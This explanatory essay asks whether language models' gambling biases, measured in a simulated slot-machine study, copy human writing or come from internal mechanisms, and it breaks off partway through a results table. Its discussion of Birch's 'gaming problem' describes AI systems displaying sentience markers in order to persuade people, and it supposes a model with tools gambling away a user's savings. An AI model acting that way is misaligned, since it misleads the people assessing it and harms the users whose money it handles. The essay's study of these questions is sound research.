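# Do language models' decision biases copy human writing or come from internal decision mechanisms?

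## How language models come to make choices, and how the dispute began

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people now ask them for help with decisions such as whether to take a gamble, which stock to buy or when to stop. The answers often depart from sound arithmetic in ways that psychologists have also seen in people. A model may raise its bet after a loss, or treat a run of wins as a reason to expect another. Few researchers doubt that these decision biases occur, but they disagree about the cause. Some think the model repeats what people write about money and luck. Others think training has created a mechanism inside the model that produces the biased choice, and some researchers and reporters have compared it to the mechanisms behind human compulsion.

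### From predicted text to a choice

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If a prompt ends by asking whether to bet or quit, the model's choice is the answer this process produces.

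The draw makes chance a part of every choice. Suppose the model gives "Bet" a raw score one point above "Quit", and gives all other tokens far lower scores. The standard formula raises the number *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum, so "Bet" comes out in about 73% of runs. Users can also set a "temperature", which divides the scores before the formula is applied. At a temperature of 0.7, the same one-point gap gives "Bet" 81% of the time. Because of this randomness, a striking line from one game is weak evidence about a model. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that chance can make two identical copies of a model act differently on identical input, so they compare repeated runs rather than single replies.

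To calculate the scores, the model first turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites each list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list a layer produces is the model's internal state at that layer. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. The values in a list depend on the text and on the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Researchers with access to the weights can record an internal state while the model processes a line about a lost bet. They can also change the state and see how that affects the next word.

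Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human-written text. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure rewards good decisions. If gamblers' memoirs and forum posts often go from "I was down two hundred" to a bigger bet, a model that predicts the bigger bet does better in training than one that predicts the gambler going home. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) draws the usual inference that models learn to replicate human language patterns and so tend to reflect human biases. But the same body of text contains probability textbooks and warnings about casinos. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) recount an early argument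 that a model which had picked up the laws of rationality from text should choose far more rationally than people do. Experiments soon produced evidence against this argument.

A model that has only been pretrained may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, first on example answers and then with rewards. The model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Schulz and Scheuber note that reward training can also cover many actions in a software environment, with the reward depending on how the whole episode turns out. A habit learned from rewards need not copy anything people wrote, so imitation alone may not explain a model's behavior.

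### What makes a choice biased

A decision bias is a tendency to depart from a chosen standard in a consistent direction rather than at random. For gambles, the usual standard is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The main example in this dispute is a simulated slot machine, which Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, built at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea. The player wins 30% of the time and then receives three times the stake. Otherwise the stake is gone. An economics blog post, *Will large language models become gambling addicts?* (2025), works the sum: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.9, so each dollar staked brings back 90 cents on average. Take off the dollar itself and the expected result is

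0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10,

a loss of ten cents per dollar. No clever pattern of stakes gets round this, because every dollar that goes into the machine carries the same −10%. A player who starts with $100 and wants the highest expected balance should stop before the first bet.

Bigger bets raise the expected loss and, much more steeply, the risk of ruin. A player who stakes the whole $100 once ends with $90 on average but has a 70% chance of ending with nothing. Staking everything three times in a row leaves an average of $72.90, with a 2.7% chance of holding $2,700 and a 97.3% chance of holding nothing.

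The basic prompt in the Gwangju game gave the model the win rate, the payout, its current balance and a log of the last five rounds, and the model had to bet or quit. A program took the answer, settled the round and wrote the next prompt. Since the model's weights stayed fixed, a loss in round two could influence round three only through the text of the prompt, which would show the loss in the log and a smaller balance. The prompt also included every number needed for the sum above, so missing information about the odds cannot explain a bet.

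Expected value is a fair standard only for a player who wants more money on average. Some of the prompts included an instruction to double the funds to $200, which is impossible without betting. A model that bets under that instruction still departs from expected value, but it may be following the instruction.

Psychologists have names for the errors that keep people at machines like this one, and the same names recur in the research on language models:

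- Loss chasing is staking more, or playing on, in order to win back earlier losses.
- The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a win is due after a run of losses.
- The hot-hand fallacy is the belief that a run of wins will continue.
- The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence an outcome that depends on chance.
- Loss aversion is giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

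The gambler's fallacy and the hot-hand fallacy are errors here because the rounds are independent. Five rounds on this machine are all losses about 17% of the time, and even then the chance of winning the sixth is still 30%.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers one explanation for several of these tendencies. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they came with, and pay less attention to their total wealth. Losses matter more to them than equal gains. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious when they are ahead and willing to gamble when they are behind. People also give small probabilities too much weight.

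An example shows how this produces loss chasing. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of a gain or loss grows with its square root, and ignore the weighting of probabilities. A player who started with $100 is now $20 down and can bet $10. Quitting fixes the loss at $20, which feels like −√20, or −4.5. Betting gives a 30% chance of getting back to even and a 70% chance of being $30 down, which feels like 0.7 × −√30, or −3.8. The bet feels better than quitting, although its expected value is worse (−$21 against −$20). The same player would have refused this bet at the start, when a 30% chance of gaining $20 would have felt like +1.3 and a 70% chance of losing $10 like −2.2. Loss aversion would only have strengthened that refusal, so it is a separate tendency from loss chasing and on its own would keep a player from gambling.

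Researchers disagree about how loss-averse people are. The usual measure, λ, is how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih compare three meta-analyses. One estimated λ at 1.96 across 150 studies, and another at 1.31 across 17. The third reanalysed the data from the first and found a λ of 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, which could not be distinguished from no loss aversion. Because these estimates vary so much, calling a model's choices "human-like" is imprecise.

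### How the dispute became public

Lee and colleagues posted the first version of the slot-machine paper in September 2025. They ran the game on four commercial chat models, two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Anthropic, and found betting patterns that they compared to gambling addiction. They then looked for causes inside a fifth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. In the abstract they wrote that language models can internalise human-like biases and decision-making mechanisms "beyond simply mimicking training data patterns". In the conclusion they went further and attributed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level" to AI systems. Newspapers covered this first version, not the heavily revised one that the group posted in November 2026.

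In October 2025 the press took up the stronger claim. Outlook Respawn's *AI Chatbots Display Human Gambling Flaws* (2025) presented the internal experiments as evidence that the systems "internalize rather than merely imitate problematic human tendencies". Corey Levitan's *AI Shows Signs of Gambling Addiction, Study Finds* (2025), written for Casino.org, agreed and added that the models chased wins and losses "exactly like gambling-addicted humans". Ynetnews' *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction* credited the researchers with the idea that AI may develop "internal structures resembling human compulsive patterns". None of the three mentioned LLaMA. A reader would have concluded that the researchers had found risky and cautious circuits inside GPT-4o-mini or Gemini, although they had only observed how those models gambled.

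Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI and had drawn attention to the paper online, told Newsweek, "They're not people, but they also don't behave like simple machines," according to WDEF's *Study Finds Popular AI Bots Show Signs Of Gambling Addiction*. He also spoke of "human-like decision biases". Both remarks fit either side of the dispute, because a model that only copied human writing would show human-like biases too.

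Several of the reports repeated one line from a game in which an OpenAI model wrote that "a win could help recover some of the losses" and then staked its last $80. Levitan called the line a textbook sign of compulsive betting. Sceptics reply that the behaviour is only learned text. Many people have written similar things about gambling, and a program trained to continue such writing could produce the line without any urge to recover its losses. The economics blogger seems to have reached this view within days. *Will large language models become gambling addicts?* quotes the claim about mechanisms "at the neural level", then concludes that the more a model trains on human writing, the more human it becomes. That conclusion is much closer to the imitation explanation than to the claim about neural mechanisms.

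Researchers had already debated this question about other behaviour. In the "naming game", players in pairs try to agree on a name for something. One group had reported that language models playing it spontaneously developed shared conventions, as human societies do. Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, replied that the models recognise the game's structure and "simply reproduce conventions" from pretraining.

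Yechiam and Tarabeih sum up the imitation view of economic choices as "LLM see, LLM do", and their experiments suggest that the copying can be very shallow. They told GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, exchange one for one, and that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount at that exchange rate, so this preference gives no information about which currency people like. The models still favoured the currency described as preferred. Because the prompt itself described the human behaviour, the result is direct evidence that models copy from the text they are given, but only indirect evidence about the effects of pretraining.

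Schulz and Scheuber made the most thorough sceptical case in November 2026. They examined 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, and found that none had excluded extrapolation from training text. They compare the models with laboratory rats used to study depression, which fail to escape shocks they could escape after earlier receiving shocks they could not. Unlike the rats, a language model has read thousands of descriptions of helplessness, so experimenters have to consider whether it is imitating them. The audit did not show that imitation explains the results of any particular study, only that the studies had not ruled it out.

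Part of the dispute comes from wording that treats copying and internal mechanisms as alternatives. Everything a language model writes depends on its internal states, whether it is reciting a memorized nursery rhyme or placing a bet, so finding that something inside the model drives its betting does not by itself count against imitation. A model could also learn a general way of choosing from human writing and apply it to games that no text describes. Its bias would then come from both human writing and an internal mechanism.

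The question is therefore whether a given bias repeats human text or comes from an internal mechanism that also makes choices in new situations, and, if there is such a mechanism, whether it resembles human compulsion. Experimenters first need to check that the bias persists when the prompt changes, because one that vanishes needs no deep explanation. Next, they have to rule out recall, where the model answers a familiar test from memory, and role-play, where it writes what a gambler would say. Comparing models before and after each stage of training can then show where the bias entered. Reading and altering the model's internal states to find out what causes the choice makes sense only after these steps. The comparison with human compulsion comes last because it requires a well-established behaviour and a known cause.

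## Four explanations of a human-like bias and what each predicts

Imitation and an internal mechanism can both be true explanations of the same bias, because the first is about where the bias came from and the second is about how the model produces it. Similarly, someone may learn to haggle by watching a parent and still use their own brain to do it.

The origin of a bias may be human writing or something else, such as the rewards in post-training. Its implementation may be narrow, linking particular words to a particular reply, or general, meaning a procedure that also works in games no text describes. These invented examples show the possible combinations:

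| Origin | Narrow link to particular wording | General procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | The model writes "I'm due a win" after "five losses in a row" because the two phrases often occur together. | From gamblers' stories the model has learned to stake more when a player is below the starting sum, and it does this in an invented game with invented money. |
| Another source | Post-training on one game rewarded the word "continue", and the model picks "continue" whenever that game's menu appears. | Post-training on many tasks gave no reward for stopping, and the model now carries on with almost anything, including a losing bet. |

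A bias of the kind in the top right cell would prove both sides of the public dispute correct.

### The explanations and their predictions

Recall is the simplest explanation. Textbooks and websites publish psychologists' test questions with the answers people usually give. If the pretraining text included a question and its usual answer, the model can reproduce that answer without working anything out.

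The role-play explanation is that the model shows a bias because it imitates the kind of person the text seems to be about. A prompt with a slot machine, a shrinking balance and a chance to win the money back reads like a gambling story, so the model continues it as a gambler would. This can happen even if the test itself never appeared in the training text, as long as stories about gamblers did.

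A learned rule also comes from human text but does not depend on a character. Training might teach the model a general way of choosing, such as raising the stake as the balance falls further below its starting point. The model would then chase losses whether it was choosing for a fund manager, a robot or no specified character.

The remaining explanation is that the bias does not come from human writing. It may come from the structure of the task. A model that always bets $10 stakes 10% of a $100 balance but 20% of a $50 balance, so its bet-to-balance ratio rises after losses. The bias could also come from the architecture, if the model gives too much weight to the latest lines of a log when it combines information across a prompt, or from post-training, if the rewards favoured continuing over stopping.

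Experimenters can try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can replace a known test item with a new one that has the same arithmetic, give the model a different character, change the training data, or alter an internal state while the model processes the prompt.

| Explanation | New item | Different character | Different training data | Altered internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
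| Recall | The bias disappears or shrinks sharply. | Little changes while the item stays recognisable. | Removing texts about the item removes the bias on that item only. | Blocking recognition of the item removes the bias there and leaves other gambles alone. |
| Role-play | The bias persists if the new item suggests the same sort of person. | The bias changes to fit the character. | Removing stories about such people weakens the bias. Removing the test items does not. | Altering the state that carries the character changes the betting along with tone and other traits. |
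| Learned rule | The bias persists wherever the situation has the same structure. | The bias may vary in size but survives in most characters. | Removing human examples of the pattern weakens the bias on all items. | Altering what the rule uses, such as the amount lost, changes choices in many games and leaves the character alone. |
| No human source | The bias persists while the responsible feature of the task or training is present. | Little changes. | The bias survives the removal of human choices from the text, and changes with the rewards, the architecture or the task format. | Choices change in many games, much as with a learned rule. |

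Suppose a model raises its stake after a loss in 60% of runs. It does the same in 58% of runs of an invented game with an invented currency, which recall cannot easily explain. The experimenter then tells the model that it is a cautious accountant. If the rate drops to 15%, role-play becomes the leading explanation. If it only drops to 55%, a learned rule and a tendency with no human source are both still possible. To separate them, the experimenter needs a model trained on different data, such as arithmetic alone, which contains no human choices.

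Real results will rarely match one explanation so clearly. A new item may confuse the model and make its answers more random, which could also reduce the bias, so a smaller bias supports recall only if the answers improve. In the character test, calling the character "cautious" amounts to an instruction about how to bet, and the model might follow it even if its bias comes from a learned rule. Using a botanist or a bus driver as the character would be a fairer test, since neither job implies much about gambling. The explanations can also combine, with the character determining which of several learned rules the model uses.

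### Internal causes and cognitive patterns

All four explanations in the table involve some internal cause, so finding one does not show which explanation is right. Researchers can get more useful evidence by altering the cause and checking whether the effect is limited to one famous puzzle, extends to everything the model writes as a gambler character, or extends to choices under risk in general.

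*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) offers a modest meaning for "internal mechanism". It suggests describing models in terms of "cognitive patterns" and adopts another writer's definition of a pattern as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". The standard example is an AI that grabs a piece of trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. The pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions would have differed without it. A loss-chasing pattern might raise the score of a larger bet whenever the log ends in a loss and the balance is below its starting point.

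This definition doesn't mention urges or feelings. Betley defends the vocabulary because it may help people understand, predict and align models. But the term covers almost everything. Even a stored reply to a textbook puzzle is a cognitive pattern, so a researcher who reports a cognitive pattern for loss chasing has said only that something inside the model affects its bets, which both sides already accepted. The claim becomes informative once the researcher can say which situations activate the pattern and what training made it influential.

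### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives an argument for why even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour could fail to reveal how it works internally. He disputes the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which at least one party always makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because the vocabulary and the time are finite.

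When someone types a sentence, a simple machine randomly picks a conversation from the list that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After the person replies, it picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything, but only by looking up what the programmers wrote. Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

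Block's reply to the objection that nobody could build the machine is that it only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence means. He calculates that if there are 10^15 meaningful English sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, then there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

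The reply works for Block, but it does not help anyone explain a real language model as a lookup table. LLaMA-3.1-8B's eight billion parameters could not hold such a list. Even the slot machine has too many situations to store one by one. If each of the five rounds in the log could be a win or a loss at any of 20 stakes, there would be 40^5, or about 102 million, different logs.

A model could still handle new logs with simpler tricks. Block also describes a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with a set of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind about the person's father. A model that only checks whether the last line of the log reports a loss needs two stored responses, and it would handle all 102 million logs. Success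 on a new log therefore shows that the model didn't memorize that log, but not that it used the whole situation.

This possibility also limits what critics of the imitation view can conclude. The essay *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval" more than as minds. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) objects to comparing models to a card catalogue, a database or a blurry compressed copy of the web. It accepts that imitation helps explain how a model writes in a known author's style, but argues that it doesn't help explain the many other things models do. This is a good objection to recall as a complete theory of language models, but it leaves open whether any single bias depends on a shallow trick.

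Block also argues that it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just as people do but had quite different psychological mechanisms. So a system that processes information differently from humans isn't necessarily just imitating them. In a footnote, Block adds that the lookup machine would be equally unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and it had no clever programmers to copy, because its processing would be just as simple. Likewise, whether a bias was copied from human writing doesn't determine how complex the mechanism behind it is.

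Real networks can also behave the same way while processing information differently. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, while a feedforward network passes information through its layers once. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (Thornhill, 2026) notes that any recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart with the same behaviour, so claims about internal dynamics need direct tests. Thornhill measured how much of the change in a system's activity came from its input and how much from its own dynamics. Internal dynamics dominated in every set of recordings from the cortex during decisions, while input dominated in five language models constructing multi-step answers. The brains and the models were doing different tasks, which might account for part of the contrast. Thornhill also compared networks that had equal accuracy and differed only in architecture, and one of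 the measures still distinguished the recurrent networks from the feedforward ones. This control is better evidence than the brain-model comparison that the method detects a difference in processing.

### The mimicry argument

Block's machine shows that behaviour can seem intelligent even when the process behind it is not. A newer argument is about when observers should suspect this. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which predators avoid because monarchs are toxic. The viceroy evolved this resemblance because it deters predators, so its wings are poor evidence that it is toxic.

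Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Emily Bender, Raphaël Millière and Johannes Jaeger had described language models as mimics, and Schwitzgebel and Pober aim to make that claim precise. A mimic has a visible feature that resembles a feature of something else. The original's feature normally indicates a hidden property, and the best explanation for why the mimic has a similar feature is that a receiver takes it as a sign of that property and reacts accordingly. The feature alone therefore gives no good reason to infer that the mimic has the property.

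Pretraining fits this description, in their view, because it selects only for similarity to human text. Changing the texts alone would change the model's replies, whereas a change in the world would affect them only if it changed the texts. When a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, the sentence is good evidence that the person knows it, but when a model produces the same sentence, its similarity to human text is enough to explain it.

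Schwitzgebel and Pober are writing about consciousness, so their argument applies to decision biases only by analogy. When a gambler writes that a win could recover the losses, the gambler normally wants to recover them. When a model writes the same line, another good explanation is that it may be imitating human writing. The log shows that the model raised its stake, but the argument casts doubt on whether it did so to win money back, which is part of the definition of loss chasing.

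They claim only that the inference fails, and they allow that the hidden property may be present anyway. Language models "might sometimes succeed in mimicry by acquiring internal states that resemble those of humans", but showing that they have done so requires a separate argument. They also accept that post-training can reward correct answers and successful actions, so the models are not pure mimics. The first concession is compatible with the table's explanation that the model learned a rule, and the second with its explanation that the tendency has no human source.

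*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) warns that careless use of the word "mimicry" begs the question, because it assumes that nothing beyond imitation is going on. Schwitzgebel and Pober largely avoid this problem because they define mimicry by the cause of a resemblance, without requiring the mimic to lack anything. Much of the commentary on gambling models lacks such a definition.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) raises a more radical objection. It argues that if an AI passes every possible test of conversation and interaction, treating it differently from a person requires appealing to something outside the interaction, which can only be a metaphysical commitment. This may be a serious problem for judgements about consciousness. It is a much weaker objection to the study of biases, because the training data and the model's weights provide evidence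 outside the interaction, and researchers with access can examine or change both.

### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raise a similar worry, based on the study of animals. Researchers have no single decisive test of whether an animal is sentient, meaning able to feel, so they look for many markers, which YFile (2023), a York University site, describes as observable behavioural and physiological properties. Andrews and Birch warn against applying this method too readily to AI systems designed to mimic human responses.

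Birch calls this difficulty the gaming problem. An AI may show the markers because it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade people (Built In, *Testing for Sentience in AI*). Gaming in this sense doesn't require a plan to deceive. Pretraining on text that describes the markers, or shows people displaying them, could be enough.

The same problem applies to claims about addiction. Clinical descriptions of problem gambling mention rising stakes, chasing losses and failed attempts to stop, and many people have written about doing these things. Training on such text would produce betting that matches the descriptions, so a match alone is weak evidence of compulsion.

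One response is to test a model's choices instead of asking it about itself. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* reports on a study, co-authored by Birch, that took its approach from animal research. In an earlier experiment, scientists had given hermit crabs electric shocks of varying strength and noted how strong a shock it took to make them abandon their shells. A trade-off between two bad outcomes is harder to copy from human writing than a statement such as "that hurts". A model could still copy one, because people also write about what they would endure and for how much. A choice test therefore gives strong evidence only when the training text has no ready answer for its particular combination of penalties and rewards.

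### Role-play as a theory of model behaviour

Role-play is one of the four explanations of a bias, but *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses it to describe everything a chat model does. The paper starts with a model that has only been pretrained, which continues text in the style of its training data. A developer turns this model into a chat assistant by adding a hidden introduction before the conversation, which describes a helpful assistant and shows how it talks. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such a character would write. The user's words add to the description during the conversation, and the character can drift far from the one the developer intended.

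On their account, the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, some more probable than others, rather than settling on one as an actor does with a part. Each new line narrows the range. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chat model has to "think of" an object. After many yes-or-no answers, the player gives up and asks what the object was, and the model names something that fits. If the player regenerates that last answer, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, so it cannot have fixed on one object at the start.

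The game shows how behaviour can reveal something about processing, because rerunning the same moment rules out a mechanism that a single answer could not. Shanahan and colleagues partly acknowledge the test's limits. A model could write the object down in hidden notes and would then stick to it. In a gambling task, varied answers would not rule out a loss-chasing rule. If a model that has lost three rounds sometimes bets and sometimes quits when an experimenter reruns the decision, it had no fixed plan, but it could still have a rule that sets the chance of betting at 60%.

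They conclude from the open range of characters that a model has no authentic voice beneath the parts it plays, and that it is "role-play all the way down". This general description fits any result. A model that chases losses, for example, could be playing a gambler, or a reckless accountant if its assigned character is an accountant. They intend the description mainly as a vocabulary and take no position on whether the characters exist as distinct representations inside the model. The role-play explanation in the table is the narrower claim that the bias depends on the character, so a bias that stayed the same for gamblers, accountants and botanists would count against it.

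Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting and playing someone who acts "starts to look a little moot" once a model can send email or use the web. If a model gambles away someone's savings, that person loses the same money whether the model was playing a character or following a learned rule. The difference still matters for fixing the bias, because giving the model a new character could remove a role-played bias but might do nothing about a learned rule.

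### Does predicting human choices require human-like processing?

Many people infer from a model's reproduction of human errors that it works as humans do. The best argument for this inference is that models are trained to predict well. Human choices are too varied for a model with limited storage to keep a separate answer for each. A compact procedure that generates the choices would predict more of them with less storage, and the procedure people use is an obvious candidate. Schwitzgebel and Pober make the related point that, in evolution, a creature that has to behave reliably as if it had a long-term memory will most easily do so by having one.

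The inference is weaker than it looks, partly because models are trained on text about choices, not the choices themselves. Gamblers are more likely to write about a disastrous night than about going home early with $20 less, so a model that predicted their writing perfectly would also overrepresent disastrous nights. People and models also have different prediction tasks. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* notes that even if the human brain is a prediction machine, as some theories hold, it predicts motor commands and sensory states, among many other things, while a language model predicts the next token.

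A system may also represent human psychology correctly without sharing it. Block imagines a robot whose computer contains a full description of your mental mechanisms. When asked a question, the computer deduces from the description what you would answer and has the robot say it. Block doubts that this is the same as thinking your thoughts, though he admits this part of the case is only a sketch. A language model could likewise compute that a gambler who is $40 down would be tempted to bet more, and output the larger bet. It would contain an accurate theory of temptation, but might have no comparable tendency when it chooses in another role.

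Different rules can also make identical predictions over a whole body of evidence. Imagine one rule that stakes $10 plus half of any shortfall below the $100 starting balance, and another that multiplies the last stake by 1.5 after a loss and repeats it after a win. The shortfall rule uses a reference point, as prospect theory does. The streak rule responds only to the last line of the log. On the Gwangju machine, where a win pays three times the stake, a short game would go like this:

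| Balance | Stake under the shortfall rule | Stake under the streak rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | Loss |
| $90.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 | Loss |
| $75.00 | $22.50 | $22.50 | Win |
| $120.00 | $10.00 | $22.50 | |

Both rules give the same stakes as long as the player keeps losing from the start, because under either rule each loss raises the next stake by half of the last one. A model that learned only from stories of unbroken losing streaks could acquire either rule and predict every stake correctly. The rules start to give different stakes after the first win. An experimenter could also distinguish them at the $75 balance by telling the model that the player arrived with $60 and won some earlier rounds that the log no longer shows. The shortfall rule would then give a stake of $10, while the streak rule would still give $22.50.

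Detailed comparisons of errors can be good evidence about processing. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* gives the example of the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to answer that B is A. This failure suggests that models store knowledge quite differently from people. If a model raised its stakes after losses, became cautious when ahead and changed its choices when told of a different starting sum, that would be much better evidence of human-like processing than loss chasing alone, because the model would match people in several connected ways.

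## What models did in the slot-machine experiments

Lee and colleagues rebuilt the behavioural half of their study for the November 2026 version, which was accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Six models now play the same game: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku, and two small models with public weights, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. As described earlier, the slot machine has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. A model starts each game with $100 and may quit before any round.

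Every bet was $10 in half the games, while in the other half the model chose its own stake, from $5 to $100. The researchers also wrote five optional additions to the basic prompt, which they call modules: a goal, an instruction to maximise rewards, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout and the win rate. Since each module could be present or absent, there were 2^5 = 32 prompts. Each model played 50 games for every combination of prompt and betting rule, or 3,200 games in total.

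| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average free bet | Bet again after first loss (fixed / free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 68% / 81% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 74% / 84% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 92% / 69% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 89% / 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 94% / 95% |
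| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 82% / 98% |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets, but the models differed so much that it is hard to identify a shared tendency. LLaMA and Gemma are about the same size and bet similar amounts, yet when they could choose their bets, LLaMA went bankrupt in 72.3% of games and Gemma in 5.4%.

Bet size alone explains some of the gap between fixed and free betting. A player who bets $10 a round needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and ten straight losses happen 2.8% of the time. A player who bets the whole $100 at once loses it in one round 70% of the time. So we can't tell from the main comparison whether the models chose badly or were just able to lose money faster.

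Bankruptcy alone is also poor evidence of loss chasing. Of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies under free betting, 320 came from a single large first bet. Such a bet is reckless by the standard of expected value, but it can't be loss chasing because the player hasn't lost anything yet.

### The three indicators

Lee and colleagues therefore score the betting itself with three indicators. The bet-to-balance ratio in a round, *r*, is the bet divided by the balance just before it.

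- Betting aggressiveness is the average of *r* over all rounds.
- Extreme betting is the share of rounds in which *r* is at least 0.5.

The third indicator, loss chasing, changed between the versions. In the first version it was a count:

(rounds after a loss with a bigger bet than the round before) ÷ (all rounds after a loss).

The November version uses a continuous score based on how much the bet-to-balance ratio rises after a loss. For two successive rounds with ratios *r₁* and *r₂*, the rise is (*r₂* − *r₁*) ÷ *r₁*.

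If a player with $100 bets $10, loses, and bets $10 again, the ratio of bet to balance rises 11%, from 10/100 to 10/90, even though the bet is the same. The player would have to cut the second bet to $9 to keep the ratio from rising. In general, when a player with balance *B* loses a bet of *b* and repeats it, the ratio rises by *b* ÷ (*B* − *b*). For a $10 bet, that is 25% when the balance falls from $50 to $40 and 100% when it falls from $20 to $10.

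A positive loss-chasing score can mean that the model staked more to recover its losses, or that it kept the same stake while its money ran down. The paper's slot-machine averages cover nearly all games, including fixed-bet games in which the model could not change its stake. Gemma has a higher average loss-chasing score than LLaMA (0.307 versus 0.166), but LLaMA scores higher on the other two indicators and went bankrupt far more often.

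The old count avoided this problem because a repeated $10 bet added nothing to it. But a model that varies its bets at random will often bet more after a loss by chance, so it helps to compare bets after losses with bets after wins. In the first version, the four commercial models on average raised their bets after 7–10% of losing streaks and 14.5–22% of winning streaks, with higher rates after longer winning streaks. They were also somewhat more likely to quit after losses than after wins. This looks more like win chasing than loss chasing, and the first version said so, although the press reports concentrated on losses.

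The first version also combined the indicators into an "irrationality index", giving betting aggressiveness a weight of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. Across prompts, the index's correlation with bankruptcy ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 depending on the model. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign of addiction-like behaviour. But most of the index measures what share of their money players stake, and players who stake a larger share on a losing machine go broke sooner, so the correlation would be high whatever their reasons for betting.

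### Matching the size of the bets

Lee and colleagues removed the arithmetic advantage of small fixed bets by capping free bets at the size of the fixed bet. They ran this comparison on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini at four maximums, with all five modules in the prompt and 50 games per group. Averaged over the three models, free betting still raised the bankruptcy rate, by 7.3 percentage points at a maximum of $10, 37.3 at $30, 22.0 at $50 and 45.3 at $70.

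This is a better comparison because the models that chose their own bets staked less per round. But GPT-4o-mini didn't play at all in 64% of the games with a fixed $70 bet, and when it did play, it never bet again after a loss. Some of the gap therefore comes from models avoiding the fixed bet, which is a sensible response to a bad bet of that size.

Gemini played every game at $70 in both groups, so refusals cannot explain its result. With fixed bets, it staked an average of $64.50 a round and went bankrupt in 20% of games. With free bets, it staked less per round, $47.90 on average, but went bankrupt in 62% of games. Its free-bet games lasted longer than its fixed-bet games (5.9 rounds compared with 2.9) and it staked more in total per game ($282 compared with $188), so it exposed more money to the machine's 10% house edge.

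The researchers then compared games at equal total stakes. By the time a player had staked $100 in total, the bankruptcy rate was 3.7 to 14 percentage points higher with free betting in the four combinations of model and prompt they checked. It was also higher in all four combinations at each of the six thresholds they tried. These 24 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same games at successive thresholds, and the researchers chose the thresholds after the runs. Still, higher total stakes do not seem to account for the whole gap.

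These comparisons depend heavily on the prompt. With the basic prompt and no modules, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum bet, whether or not they chose their own bets.

### Choosing again after a loss

Free betting lets a model pick an amount, change it every round and stake everything. Lee and colleagues tested LLaMA under four conditions to separate these freedoms.

| Condition | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
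|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program sets the bet at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
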